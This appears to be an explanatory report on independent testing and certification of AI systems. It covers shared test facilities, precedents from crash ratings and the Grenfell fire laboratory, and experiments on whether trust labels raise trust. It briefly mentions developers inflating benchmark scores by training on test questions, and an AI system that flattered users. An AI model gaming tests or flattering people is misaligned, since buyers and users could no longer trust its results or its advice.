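A useful report would include the software version, the table, pictures of the 32 missed patches, the name of whoever paid, and a list of what the site did not test, such as pipes under insulation. A buyer could then work out an average for their own site. For example, at a power station where half the pipes are in steam and the rest are evenly split between dry and wet, the robot should find about 82% of the patches if the station's steam is like the laboratory's. In *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, Crick (2026) likewise says of AI tests in general that a buyer needs to know the conditions, the uncertainty, and how far the result applies in the buyer's own setting.

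### What tests in British manufacturing found

The High Value Manufacturing (HVM) Catapult is a network of British research centres that help manufacturers adopt new technology. Its *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) describes tests of six industrial AI systems, none of which proved ready for general use.

One system was a real robot for inspecting sites such as railways and construction projects. Its users type commands in ordinary English, which a large language model turns into instructions. The robot responded correctly to 88% of valid commands and scored 81% for dealing safely with invalid ones. It scored 65% for consistency and only 17% for handling unclear or unusually worded commands. HVM Catapult recommended that a person supervise or approve every command until the robot improves.

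Another system, which the National Manufacturing Institute Scotland (NMIS) developed with the defence company Thales, uses a camera to check bolts during assembly. Its performance fell by 83% in bright light and by 98% on images of normal sharpness. The verdict was "NOT safe for production". Yet the system scored 81% on the group of tests that included those two failures. A buyer who saw only that score would not have known that brighter lighting could disable the system.

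The other four tests found problems that a simple accuracy score would probably have missed:

- Software that looks for flaws in woven fabric was good at picking out defective samples but worse at marking where the defect was. It may have been reacting to something else in the image.
- An ultrasound tool for finding defects in composite parts failed on any material other than the one its developers had trained it on.
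- A model that predicts the thickness of battery electrodes gave widely varying answers when testers fed it the same data repeatedly.
- Models for controlling high-temperature furnaces had typical errors of 35% to 46%, too large to guide production.

These documented outcomes support the idea that testing under varied conditions exposes faults, but the reporting is weaker than the testing. HVM Catapult does not give the number of trials or margins of error for most of the scores. Under deliberate attack, some of the bolt detector's results dropped by 33.3% and 66.7%, which is what a test on three images would produce, though a larger test could too. The robot got 12% of valid commands wrong by one measure, but the recommendations put its error rate on valid commands at 35%, which seems to come from the consistency test. The electrode model received full marks for a group of tests that included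 repeatable behaviour under controlled conditions, but 20% for repeatability in a separate test. There may be good explanations for all of this, but a buyer could not work them out from the scores.

HVM Catapult presents the six cases as an argument for third-party testing, but NMIS helped to develop the bolt detector, and the centre that tested the furnace models describes them as its own. Both deserve credit for publishing poor results for their own work. Publicly supported researchers have less to lose by doing this than a company with a product to sell, so the cases don't show how a commercial supplier would behave.

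### Europe's Testing and Experimentation Facilities

The European Union has built four networks of test sites, one each for health, manufacturing, cities, and farming and food. The European Commission puts their budgets at €40 million to €60 million each and more than €220 million in total, with the EU and its member states sharing the cost. Any technology company in Europe can use them, usually once it has a working prototype but before the product is on the market.

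By the end of 2024 the four networks had supported 311 users, 53 of them small or medium-sized companies. Nobody had systematic data on how much these users had benefited. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that EU-funded AI infrastructure for smaller companies met important needs but was running late. According to an undated European Commission count, the farming network, agrifoodTEF, was delivering just over 50 services. Its eventual aim was to help more than 5,000 innovators.

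The health network publishes the most detailed figures. TEF-Health's *Impact* counts 158 contracts with 100 organisations, almost all of them small or medium-sized. On average, each contract moved a product up 0.9 levels on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system working in ordinary use). The scale measures how close a product is to market rather than how safe it is. Without a comparison group, we also cannot tell how far the products would have progressed anyway. Worse, a facility gets no credit on this measure for finding a serious fault and sending a product back to the laboratory, although this may be the most valuable thing it can do.

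TEF-Health's first service shows that a "test" can be limited to reviewing documents. Median Technologies, a French company that makes software for finding cancers in medical images, asked France's national testing laboratory, LNE, to assess how it develops and evaluates its products. LNE reviewed the company's design documents, risk analysis and evaluation plan, but did not run the software on any scans. It found places where information was missing, which helped the company prepare for certification.

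The organisations behind these networks make much more ambitious claims for them. agrifoodTEF tells companies that buyers now want "proof" that a product works on real farms and is safe. LNE presents the networks as a way to develop trustworthy AI in Europe. The number of customers is documented, but there is still no published evidence that farms or hospitals using the tested products have fewer accidents.

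### The Centre for AI Measurement

National measurement institutes normally make sure that a kilogram in one laboratory is the same as a kilogram in another. Britain's institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), officially launched its Centre for AI Measurement on 10 November 2026. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice from the government's technology department (DSIT), values the work at £10.5 million over four years, or about £2.6 million a year. The department gave NPL the contract without a competition.

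The Centre for AI Measurement will research evaluation methods, help companies develop assurance products, and share knowledge among people who work on assurance. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* promises more "repeatable and comparable" ways of assessing AI, including methods for defining what a test measures and how uncertain the result is. It is much too early for results, since NPL was still asking the public in October which testing problems it should tackle first.

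Definitions can matter more than the amount of data. Waymo and the insurers' researchers used human crash rates for San Francisco that differed fivefold. An agreed definition, rather than more miles of data, would have closed most of that gap, and an institute that doesn't sell cars is well placed to write one. But defining measures for AI is harder than defining the kilogram, because qualities such as robustness have no agreed unit.

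Countries will also need to agree with one another. A network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared guidance should make the members' results easier to compare, but it does not show that their laboratories would get the same answer.

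### Singapore's pilot and the AILuminate benchmark

Singapore began its Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025. It paired 17 organisations using generative AI, including banks, a hospital and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms. They tested whole applications, such as a tool that summarises medical reports, rather than the general-purpose models inside them. Testing the application comes closer to what a hospital needs to know, because the same model may work well in one application and badly in another.

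AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* mainly offers lessons about how to test. None of the participants had suitable test data ready, so people and AI systems had to create it. Human experts could not mark enough answers alone, so testers often used AI models as judges. This worked only with careful design and checks against human judgement. The testers also found it useful to examine the steps inside an application, not just its final answers. A hospital could use all this advice to plan its own test, but the advice doesn't tell the hospital which product to buy.

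MLCommons, a non-profit whose members include many technology companies, runs a shared benchmark called AILuminate. The first version, from December 2024, graded chatbots by how often they gave unsafe answers to prompts in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers can practise on one set of prompts, while MLCommons keeps another set secret for the official test. The grades allow comparisons between models, but they concern what a chatbot writes, so a power company can learn little from them about whether an AI system will control a pump correctly.

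MLCommons now plans a larger scheme, the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, which would offer private tests before release, a simple risk label for buyers, and versions for particular languages and industries. Its announcement mostly describes what the programme "will" or "should" do. Google and Microsoft are among the backers, and both sell models that the programme could grade.

### Who controls the neutral ground?

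Companies may prefer a shared facility to a rival's laboratory because they can show an unfinished product there without helping a competitor. In American medicine, people disagree about whether the proposed facilities would be neutral.

The Coalition for Health AI includes large hospital systems, universities and technology companies. In December 2023 several of its leaders published a proposal in the medical journal *JAMA* for a national network of "assurance laboratories". A developer would take a tool to a laboratory, which would test it on patient records and report how well it worked for different groups of patients. Two federal officials, one from the FDA, co-wrote the proposal.

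Critics objected that the hospitals likely to run the laboratories also develop AI tools or invest in companies that do, and that Microsoft and Google belonged to the coalition. A start-up might have to submit its product to a competitor for evaluation. In 2024 Republican members of Congress wrote to the FDA that the plan looked like an attempt at regulatory capture. The Trump administration's health department later distanced itself from the coalition.

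The coalition chose large hospitals because they have the records from many patients that a laboratory needs. It also proposed that laboratories disclose their conflicts of interest, but a start-up that learns of a conflict still needs another laboratory to test its product. It might be better for the hospitals to supply the records and for an organisation without products of its own to run the tests. The plan is still much better documented than any results from it.

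### What sharing adds

The most obvious benefit is that products face the same conditions. If a second company's robot also met the 400 patches and found 75% of those in steam, a power station could reasonably prefer it for steamy areas. With two tests that the companies had designed themselves, the difference between 68% and 75% would mean nothing. (With only 50 patches in steam it could still be chance.)

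Sharing also spreads costs. Suppose the pipes, steam supply and instruments cost £400,000 and a robot company needs them for two weeks a year. If 20 companies share them, each pays £20,000 plus running costs. Users seem to notice the savings, although the evidence is indirect. The European Commission's *The Digital Europe Programme* (2025) reports that about 61% of users of several EU-funded services found them more affordable than the alternatives, but those services included supercomputers, training courses and business advice as well as test facilities. Part of the saving also comes from subsidies. TEF-Health gives smaller companies discounts and sometimes charges them nothing, and it will be hard to keep doing this if public funding ends.

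Pooling rare cases may be a shared facility's most important safety benefit. A hospital that sees five patients a year with an unusual tumour would need 20 years to collect 100 cases, while forty such hospitals together would need six months. One EU project, the European Federation for Cancer Images, already lists 46 datasets with about 200,000 images from some 20,000 patients and nine types of cancer. No single supplier could easily assemble that. Because the images average about ten per patient, the collection provides less evidence than 200,000 independent cases would. A rare cancer in a group the hospitals seldom treat will also be rare in the collection.

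### Do crash ratings predict injuries?

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) is the best precedent for a shared test with published results. Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support it. It crashes new cars under standard conditions and gives each a star rating. European law already required cars to pass a frontal crash test at 56 kilometres an hour, but for many years Euro NCAP ran its own at 64.

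When Euro NCAP published its first crash-test results in 1997, the Rover 100 earned one star out of four. Sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making the car by the end of the year. Carmakers protested that the test was too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo did so that July. By 2001 Euro NCAP had added a fifth star, and a Renault had earned it.

Euro NCAP's star ratings are useful only if they predict what happens on the road. Anders Kullgren, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall tested this in 2010 with data from Swedish crashes between two cars. Both cars are in the same collision, so comparing the injuries in each helps to separate the protection the car gives from the severity of the crash. People in five-star cars had a 10% lower risk of any injury than people in two-star cars, a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury, and a 68% lower risk of death. The estimate for deaths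 is uncertain by 32 percentage points either way because there were few deaths. Tingvall had chaired Euro NCAP, so he was partly evaluating his own programme.

A 2007 study of British crashes by Maria Segui-Gomez and colleagues was less encouraging. It compared Euro NCAP's separate scores for parts of the body, such as the head and chest, with people's actual injuries to those parts. Only the score for the area from the pelvis to the knee in frontal crashes predicted injuries. Both studies may be right, because a car that does well overall may be better built in ways that a detailed score doesn't capture. Together, they suggest that a buyer should rely on the difference between two stars and five, not on small differences in points.

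Carmakers do design for the test. In 2012 IIHS, the US insurers' research institute, introduced a difficult new test that drove the front corner on the driver's side into a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and ratings improved. In 2016 the institute crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had "good" ratings on the driver's side. Only one would have earned a "good" rating there. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened the tested side and left the passenger with less protection.

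Designing a car for the test can still make it safer in real crashes. A stronger driver's side protects drivers, and the institute responded by rating the passenger's side as well. Euro NCAP also keeps making its tests harder, so the Fiat Punto fell from five stars in 2005 to none in 2017, although the car had changed little. Crash tests can be somewhat predictable and remain useful because a steel beam that works in the laboratory also works on the road. AI developers, however, can sometimes raise a model's score without making it work better in practice, for example by training it on the test questions.

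### What a facility cannot establish

A good result at one site does not prove safety at another. The ultrasound tool failed when the composite material changed, and the bolt detector failed when the lighting changed. A facility can reduce this problem by testing more conditions, but a hospital or factory will still need a smaller test of its own. The result also does not cover later versions, so strictly speaking, the robot's report expires when the company releases version 3.3.

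A facility also cannot decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers can report that the robot misses a third of the corrosion when it works in steam, but whether that is good enough depends on what the pipe carries, who else inspects it, and how many people work beside it. A power station might accept the robot for a cooling-water pipe and refuse it for a high-pressure steam pipe. Euro NCAP similarly rates cars but leaves governments to decide which ones people may buy.

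A facility also struggles to be independent of its funders. NPL wants its centre to become an "independent national resource". It sells no AI products, which is an advantage, but the government that funds it wants businesses to adopt AI faster. NPL's chief executive also sits on the board of the HVM Catapult, whose AI validation work NPL helps to lead. Nothing suggests that these ties have affected any result, but they would become awkward if the centre ever had to criticise the Catapult's methods.

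The European networks have a more open conflict of purpose. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes them as a way for innovators to "demonstrate their value and readiness for the market". The same staff may find it difficult both to help a company succeed and to judge whether it should.

### Grenfell Tower and the fire laboratory

On 14 June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. A recent refurbishment had covered the outside of the building in flammable panels and insulation. The public inquiry's final report, from September 2024, blamed many organisations, including the companies that sold these products, and criticised the laboratory that had tested some of the products.

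The Building Research Establishment (BRE) was a government research body until it was privatised in 1997, and builders in Britain and abroad respected it. The inquiry found that much of its work on the fire safety of external walls since 1991 had suffered from unprofessional conduct, poor reporting and a lack of scientific rigour. BRE staff sometimes advised manufacturers on how best to pass the tests. In some cases, the inquiry found, BRE wanted to keep existing customers happy at the expense of public safety.

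Celotex made most of the insulation on the tower. Early in 2014 BRE tested a wall that contained it, and the wall failed. In May they tried again with fire-resistant boards at critical points in the wall, and it passed. BRE's report didn't mention the boards, so readers would have thought the wall had passed without them. Celotex then used the test to sell the insulation for tall buildings. The inquiry concluded that Celotex had set out to mislead its customers and that BRE had been complicit.

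A small amount of the insulation on the tower came from another company, Kingspan. It had tested a wall containing its product at BRE in 2005, and for years it cited this test to sell the product for tall buildings of many designs. But the test applied only to the complete wall that BRE had burned, so it could not support using the product in other designs. It also did not cover the version Kingspan sold after changing the product's composition in 2006. Kingspan withdrew its claims about the test in 2020.

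Architects and builders who would have doubted a manufacturer's own claims had less reason to doubt a report with BRE's name on it. The same could happen if the supplier of a robot or a scan reader advertises that it has been through a well-known facility without saying what the facility tested or found. A document review like the one Median Technologies received is useful to the company, but a hospital might easily take "assessed by TEF-Health" to mean much more.

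BRE's role in advising manufacturers is also a warning for AI facilities that both advise companies and test their systems. Advice is valuable, especially to small companies, so one solution is to have one team advise the company and another, which has never worked with it, carry out the final test.

### Safeguards and what each prevents

Accreditation is meant to prevent incompetent testing. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory has qualified staff, calibrated instruments and sound procedures, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The inquiry found that the UK Accreditation Service, which had assessed BRE, had relied too heavily on the candour of the organisations it was assessing. Accreditors mostly see procedures and samples of past work, so they may not notice boards left out of a report.

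Comparisons between laboratories can catch errors that an inspection of paperwork would miss. An organiser sends the same item to several laboratories, then compares each result with a reference value. One common measure is

E = (laboratory's result − reference value) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ and U₂ are the stated uncertainties of the laboratory's result and of the reference value. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory. Suppose a laboratory reports that a robot finds 92% of corrosion patches, plus or minus 3 points, and the reference value is 85%, plus or minus 2. The score is 7 / √(9 + 4), or about 1.9. Either the laboratory's conditions were easier than it thought or it has understated its uncertainty. This also stops laboratories from winning customers by quietly being lenient. Software is well suited to such comparisons, since every laboratory can receive an identical copy.

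Hidden test items prevent suppliers from preparing for the exact questions. The 2016 passenger-side crash tests had the same effect unintentionally, because manufacturers did not know that anyone would test that side. A facility has to replace the items regularly, since suppliers learn a little about them from every score, and its coaches should not know the items.

Publishing failures stops companies from repeating a test until they pass. If a poor product has a 20% chance of passing by luck, five attempts give it a 67% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). Celotex's customers would have had good reason to ask questions if they had known about the failed test earlier that year.

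Small companies might avoid a facility that published everything, particularly while their products were unfinished. TEF-Health groups its figures by country so that nobody can identify its customers. A reasonable compromise would be to keep development tests private and publish every official test, pass or fail, that a company starts in order to make a claim to buyers.

Governments need to follow the same rule. In 2001 BRE carried out a fire test for the British government on aluminium panels with a polyethylene core, the type that later covered Grenfell Tower. The panels burned violently, but the government did not publish the result, and builders kept using them.

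## Do people and companies trust AI more once it has been checked?

Surveys suggest that people want somebody to check AI, but experiments have given mixed results on whether certificates increase trust. A bad check can also give people confidence, as it did for the fire laboratory's customers. Confidence will follow safety only if people trust a system more after a good check than after a poor one, and few of the experiments have examined whether people can tell the two apart.

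### What people say

Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66% used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least a fifth of respondents used AI without being willing to trust it.

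The researchers had asked some of the same questions in 17 of these countries in late 2022. Since then, the share of people there who considered AI trustworthy had fallen from 63% to 56%, even as AI use grew. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the two surveys questioned different people, so they show a general trend rather than individuals changing their minds.

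In the later survey, 83% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that came with assurances such as human oversight, monitoring of its reliability and independent verification. KPMG sells AI assurance and helped to pay for the survey, but American polls also found support for outside oversight. When Gallup asked about 3,100 adults in spring 2025 who should test AI for safety, 72% chose independent experts. In a Pew survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 58% worried that government regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 21% worried that it would go too far. All these surveys predate the AI incidents of 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

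These answers are weak evidence that checks would raise trust. People can say yes without having to act on it, and few would say that a safety check would make them trust a system less. Respondents also have to imagine who does the checking, and they presumably imagine a good checker. Some may only mean that AI companies ought to face checks, whether or not they would trust the results.

### Experiments with labels

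Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. They then learned about a real Swiss label that covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated their trust again as if each system had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses.

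The experiment had no control group, and participants saw a label between two identical questions. Some may have guessed what the researchers were interested in and raised their ratings for that reason alone. The increases were also modest, even though about 81% of the same people said they would prefer an AI with a label and 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision.

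In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by showing the label to only some participants in three experiments, with 128, 232 and 846 people. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decided whom to interview. On a seven-point scale, the label raised their belief in MyJob's competence by about 1 point in the first experiment and 2.1 points in the second, or 2.6 points when the label listed the criteria the system had met.

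Those two experiments recruited people through social media and personal messages. The third used a British sample chosen to resemble the population, and the label raised belief in the system's competence by 0.8 points, less than in the other two. The effect was about the same for high-stakes decisions and for music recommendations. People were also somewhat more inclined to use the labelled system.

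The third experiment also found that labels can lower people's opinion of products without them. After seeing a labelled system, people rated the competence of a second, unlabelled system at 3.9, compared with 4.2 among people who had seen no label. The researchers told everyone that the second system had no certificate, which a seller would rarely do, so the effect may be weaker in a real market. If it does occur there, it would give companies a reason to have their products checked, but it would also penalise safe products whose makers could not afford a certificate.

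Two other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reported that seals generally made no difference to people's trust in AI systems, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted a seal showing that the system had been formally verified, but this was also the kind they understood least.

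Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property for every possible input. For example, a proof could establish that an investment program never gives a risky portfolio to anyone who asks for a safe one. For that one property, the proof is stronger evidence than any test, such as trying the program on 10,000 imaginary clients.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, examined whether formal verification would persuade people. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it to give an adviser to invest. Each person read about one of four advisers.

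| Adviser | Trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, nothing said about checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified by the inspection company TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

Chance could easily explain the differences among the three AI advisers. People who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better, although the description included little about how it worked. The money was imaginary, and real investors might have been more careful. But the results differ sharply from earlier American surveys that Tausch and colleagues cite, in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important when choosing an adviser.

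### What patients look for

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026), compared several kinds of reassurance at once. They asked 340 American patients to imagine their doctor had recommended a smartwatch that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. Each patient saw 16 pairs of labels for the watch and, for each pair, chose which label would make them trust the watch more and which would make them more likely to use it. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a label's chance of being chosen.

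| Feature of the label | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Reports high rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Says that a clinician checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| States the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Shares data only if the patient opts in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| Reports external rather than internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
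| Promises proactive rather than reactive auditing | +0.1 | +0.7 |

External validation barely mattered to patients, and proactive auditing had no measurable effect. In a second experiment, in which patients rated labels one at a time, neither made a clear difference. Yet external validation showed how many patients Epic's sepsis program missed. Patients who ignore it overlook some of the best available evidence about whether a tool will work in their own hospital.

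However, the comparison may somewhat understate the effect of auditing. Only some labels mentioned regulatory approval, but all of them promised some kind of auditing, so patients were choosing between two reassuring statements about audits. They might have been much less likely to choose a watch with no audits at all. The patients were also volunteers from a research registry, and about 78% had a university degree.

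When patients rated labels one at a time, regulatory approval and clinician oversight made them more willing to use the watch, but neither clearly raised agreement with the statement "I would trust the results from this AI device". Both also made patients less likely to want a second opinion. Skipping a second opinion saves time if the approval was sound, but removes a chance to catch the mistake if it was not.

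### Why do the results conflict?

What the researchers told people about the certificate may be part of the explanation. The certified adviser's description included a warning that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". People who saw the MyJob label read that a panel of experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI, with no such warning. If the warning caused the difference, an honest label that included its limits would persuade fewer people than one that left them out.

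Who issues a label probably matters as well. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, for *Bridging the Communication Gap*. They found that the credibility of whoever awarded a label was one of the main influences on the interviewees' trust. The interviewees disagreed about whether companies could credibly certify themselves. The Swiss interviewees in Scharowski and colleagues' research wanted auditors with no financial ties to the company.

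Fischer and colleagues also describe a theory that labels work best for systems that people already consider moderately trustworthy, and do little for those they trust a great deal or hardly at all. This might explain why the Swiss label raised trust less for low-stakes uses, which people already trusted. It is not much help in explaining why the MyJob label worked and the TÜV certificate did not, because the two systems had similar ratings without a label. Average trust in the investment adviser was 54% of the way up the scale, and belief in the system's competence in the third of de Almeida and colleagues' experiments was also about 54% of the way up, although the questionnaires differed.

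Most of these experiments also measure reactions to a description of an imaginary product, and people's ratings can change without their behaviour changing much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with an AI system that tended to flatter them. Explicit warnings about the flattery lowered their trust by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations but had little effect on how much the system's advice influenced them. A favourable label might also change ratings more than behaviour.

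People's experience of using an AI system can soon affect their trust in it more than a certificate does. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a company's summary of an academic paper, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, a certificate raised their average trust score from 3.19 to 3.53 and made them slightly less watchful. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. People were more disappointed by an unreliable system if it had a certificate. The certificate also helped people who used the unreliable system by making them more likely to follow its advice when it was right.

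This is encouraging for products whose mistakes users can see. But missed tumours can stay hidden for years, so a misleading certificate for an AI that reads scans may influence users for much longer than the one in the experiment did.

### Seals with nothing behind them

MyJob and its label were fictional, so nobody had audited the system. TÜV's AI laboratory is real, but it was not yet certifying AI systems when Tausch and colleagues used its name. These experiments therefore measured how people respond when they believe a check took place. A company that faked the label and the description could presumably raise trust just as much.

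People are not good at spotting invented trust marks. *Britain's Trust Problem*, a survey by the certification company Amtivo, mixed ten real British trust marks with three invented ones, including one for a "Residential Electrical Safety Authority". According to its headline, one in three people fell for the fakes. This figure needs some caution because Amtivo gains if companies worry about the credibility of their certificates.

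A real seal can be misleading too. In 2011 the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that did not. Those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy, judging by a security company's tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Dubious websites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were loose enough for many of them to qualify. The Better Business Bureau's seal, which had stricter requirements, did not have this problem. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it claimed to carry out.

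People can also assume that a genuine seal covers more than it does. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but shoppers took it as a sign that the products were good. A hospital could make the same mistake with a certificate that covers how an AI scan reader stores data but not how many tumours it finds.

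Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same scan reader with the same seal and varying only the facts about the audit. One group would read that the supplier chose the auditor and nobody repeated the measurements, and the other that a regulator assigned the auditor at random and a second team checked the work. In Gujarat, audits were unreliable under arrangements like the first, and auditors reported much more honestly under arrangements like the second. If both groups trusted the scan reader equally, the seal would be raising trust regardless of how the audit was done. Zhu and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared two kinds of validation and two kinds of auditing, and they found only tiny differences.

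### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is fragile, because bad news destroys it more easily than good news builds it. He based this partly on a study in which 103 students read 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear power plant near their home and rated how strongly each would affect their trust in its managers. The bad news had much stronger effects. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had received legal authority to shut the plant down. On this evidence, oversight can raise trust if the overseers have real power.

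Critics such as Mathew White and Richard Eiser later pointed out that much of Slovic's bad news concerned specific events, like an accident, while much of the good news concerned general policies. Vivid events may affect people more than general policies do, whether the news is good or bad. Slovic's students were also predicting how they would react, as people do in surveys about AI.

The investment experiment offers a small test with more closely matched good and bad news. After participants made their decisions, half learned that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Average trust across the whole sample fell from 3.13 to 2.99. Because the two groups were equal in size, the losses must have lowered trust by more than the gains raised it. This fits Slovic's theory, although people who hire an adviser expect to make money, so they may have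 learned less from a gain than from a loss.

There is a longer record of public attitudes to driverless cars. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly surveys roughly 1,000 Americans on whether they would be afraid to ride in one.

| Survey | Afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| January 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
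| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

From 2021, respondents could also say they were unsure, so the later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. Differences of up to about five points between surveys may be due to chance.

The figures for 2018 fit Slovic's theory well. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Fear rose by ten points between late 2017 and April 2018, and had hardly fallen by January 2019. But fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017 without any comparably dramatic good news, so trust can also recover quickly. The 13-point rise before the 2023 survey did not follow a fatal robotaxi crash. AAA suggested that people may have been reacting to crashes in ordinary cars whose drivers relied too much on driver-assistance systems. Fear did not increase in the first survey after Cruise's accident in October 2023.

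National opinion did not follow the safety evidence closely either. Waymo's crash record grew longer and remained good, yet AAA found that more people were afraid of self-driving vehicles in 2025 than in 2021. However, AAA asks about self-driving vehicles in general, and most Americans did not live near a Waymo service. In San Francisco, where people could see and use robotaxis, polls by the political group GrowSF found that voters' support for them rose from about 44% in September 2023 to about 67% in July 2025, despite the Cruise accident. Familiarity is the most obvious explanation, but Cruise's departure and Waymo's good record may also have contributed, and the polls cannot separate these effects.

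### Insurers

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so their decisions are better evidence of confidence than survey answers. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the American insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording would have excluded claims involving almost any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes policy wording for much of the industry, made standard exclusions for generative AI available to American liability insurers.

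These exclusions are optional, and AIG said it had no plans to use its own, so the filings do not show how many customers have lost cover. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to carefully tested and untested products, much as some underwriters treated chemical companies alike after Bhopal. An insurer that uses one either cannot tell good AI systems from bad ones or doesn't think trying is worth the cost.

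Other insurers will cover AI systems if they can examine them first. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered insurance against poor AI performance since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling similar cover through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. Their assessments affect the terms customers get, but the insurers carry out or control these assessments themselves, which is different from accepting a certificate that the supplier bought elsewhere.

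Companies that sell AI audits often claim that an audit will make insurance cheaper. To establish this, an insurer would have to compare the premiums and claims of audited and unaudited systems that do similar work, and public figures of this kind are hard to find. A discount alone would not prove that audits reduce accidents, because careful companies may be more likely to pay for an audit, and insurers could sensibly charge them less even if the audit changed nothing.

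### What makes companies buy?

The best evidence that certificates win business comes from manufacturing rather than AI. A 2006 study by Ann Terlaak and Andrew King followed American factories over 11 years, during which some were certified under ISO 9000, the international quality management standard. The certified factories grew faster afterwards, especially in industries where buyers found it hard to learn about suppliers. We would expect this pattern if buyers relied on the certificate in place of their own knowledge of a supplier.

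But Terlaak and King found that improvements in the factories' operations did not explain the growth. Buyers seem to have rewarded the certificate itself, much as participants in the experiments rewarded a label. The factories also chose whether and when to seek certification, and a factory might have done so because a large customer had already promised it more orders. That would not easily explain why the effect was larger where buyers knew less.

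FDA authorisation has not been enough to make American hospitals and clinics use medical AI widely. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for procedures that used it. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by the end of that period, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing eye disease in people with diabetes, had produced more than 10,000 claims each. The study could count only devices with their own billing codes, so it missed tools that hospitals used without charging separately. The use it did count was much more common in richer areas and near university hospitals, which suggests that money and expertise strongly affected who used medical AI.

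People and companies also adopt AI that nobody has independently certified. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users two months after OpenAI released it in November 2022. It was free, easy to try and useful. Once some employees start using such a tool, a company may adopt it to keep up with competitors, whatever its managers think about safety. Rising adoption would therefore be poor evidence that a new audit scheme had worked, even if both began in the same year.

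Companies that sell AI certificates say that certified products sell faster, and some customers ask for certificates in their contracts. But an AI supplier that wins a contract after being certified may also have cut its price, improved its product or hired more sales staff. Stronger evidence would come from comparing similar suppliers that obtained the same certificate at different times, and checking whether each one's sales rose only after it was certified.

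The NHS's purchases of AI tools that read scans cannot show whether checking a product increases trust in it, because every bidder had to meet the same regulatory requirements. The requirements limited which companies could compete, but they don't explain why a hospital network chose one product over another.
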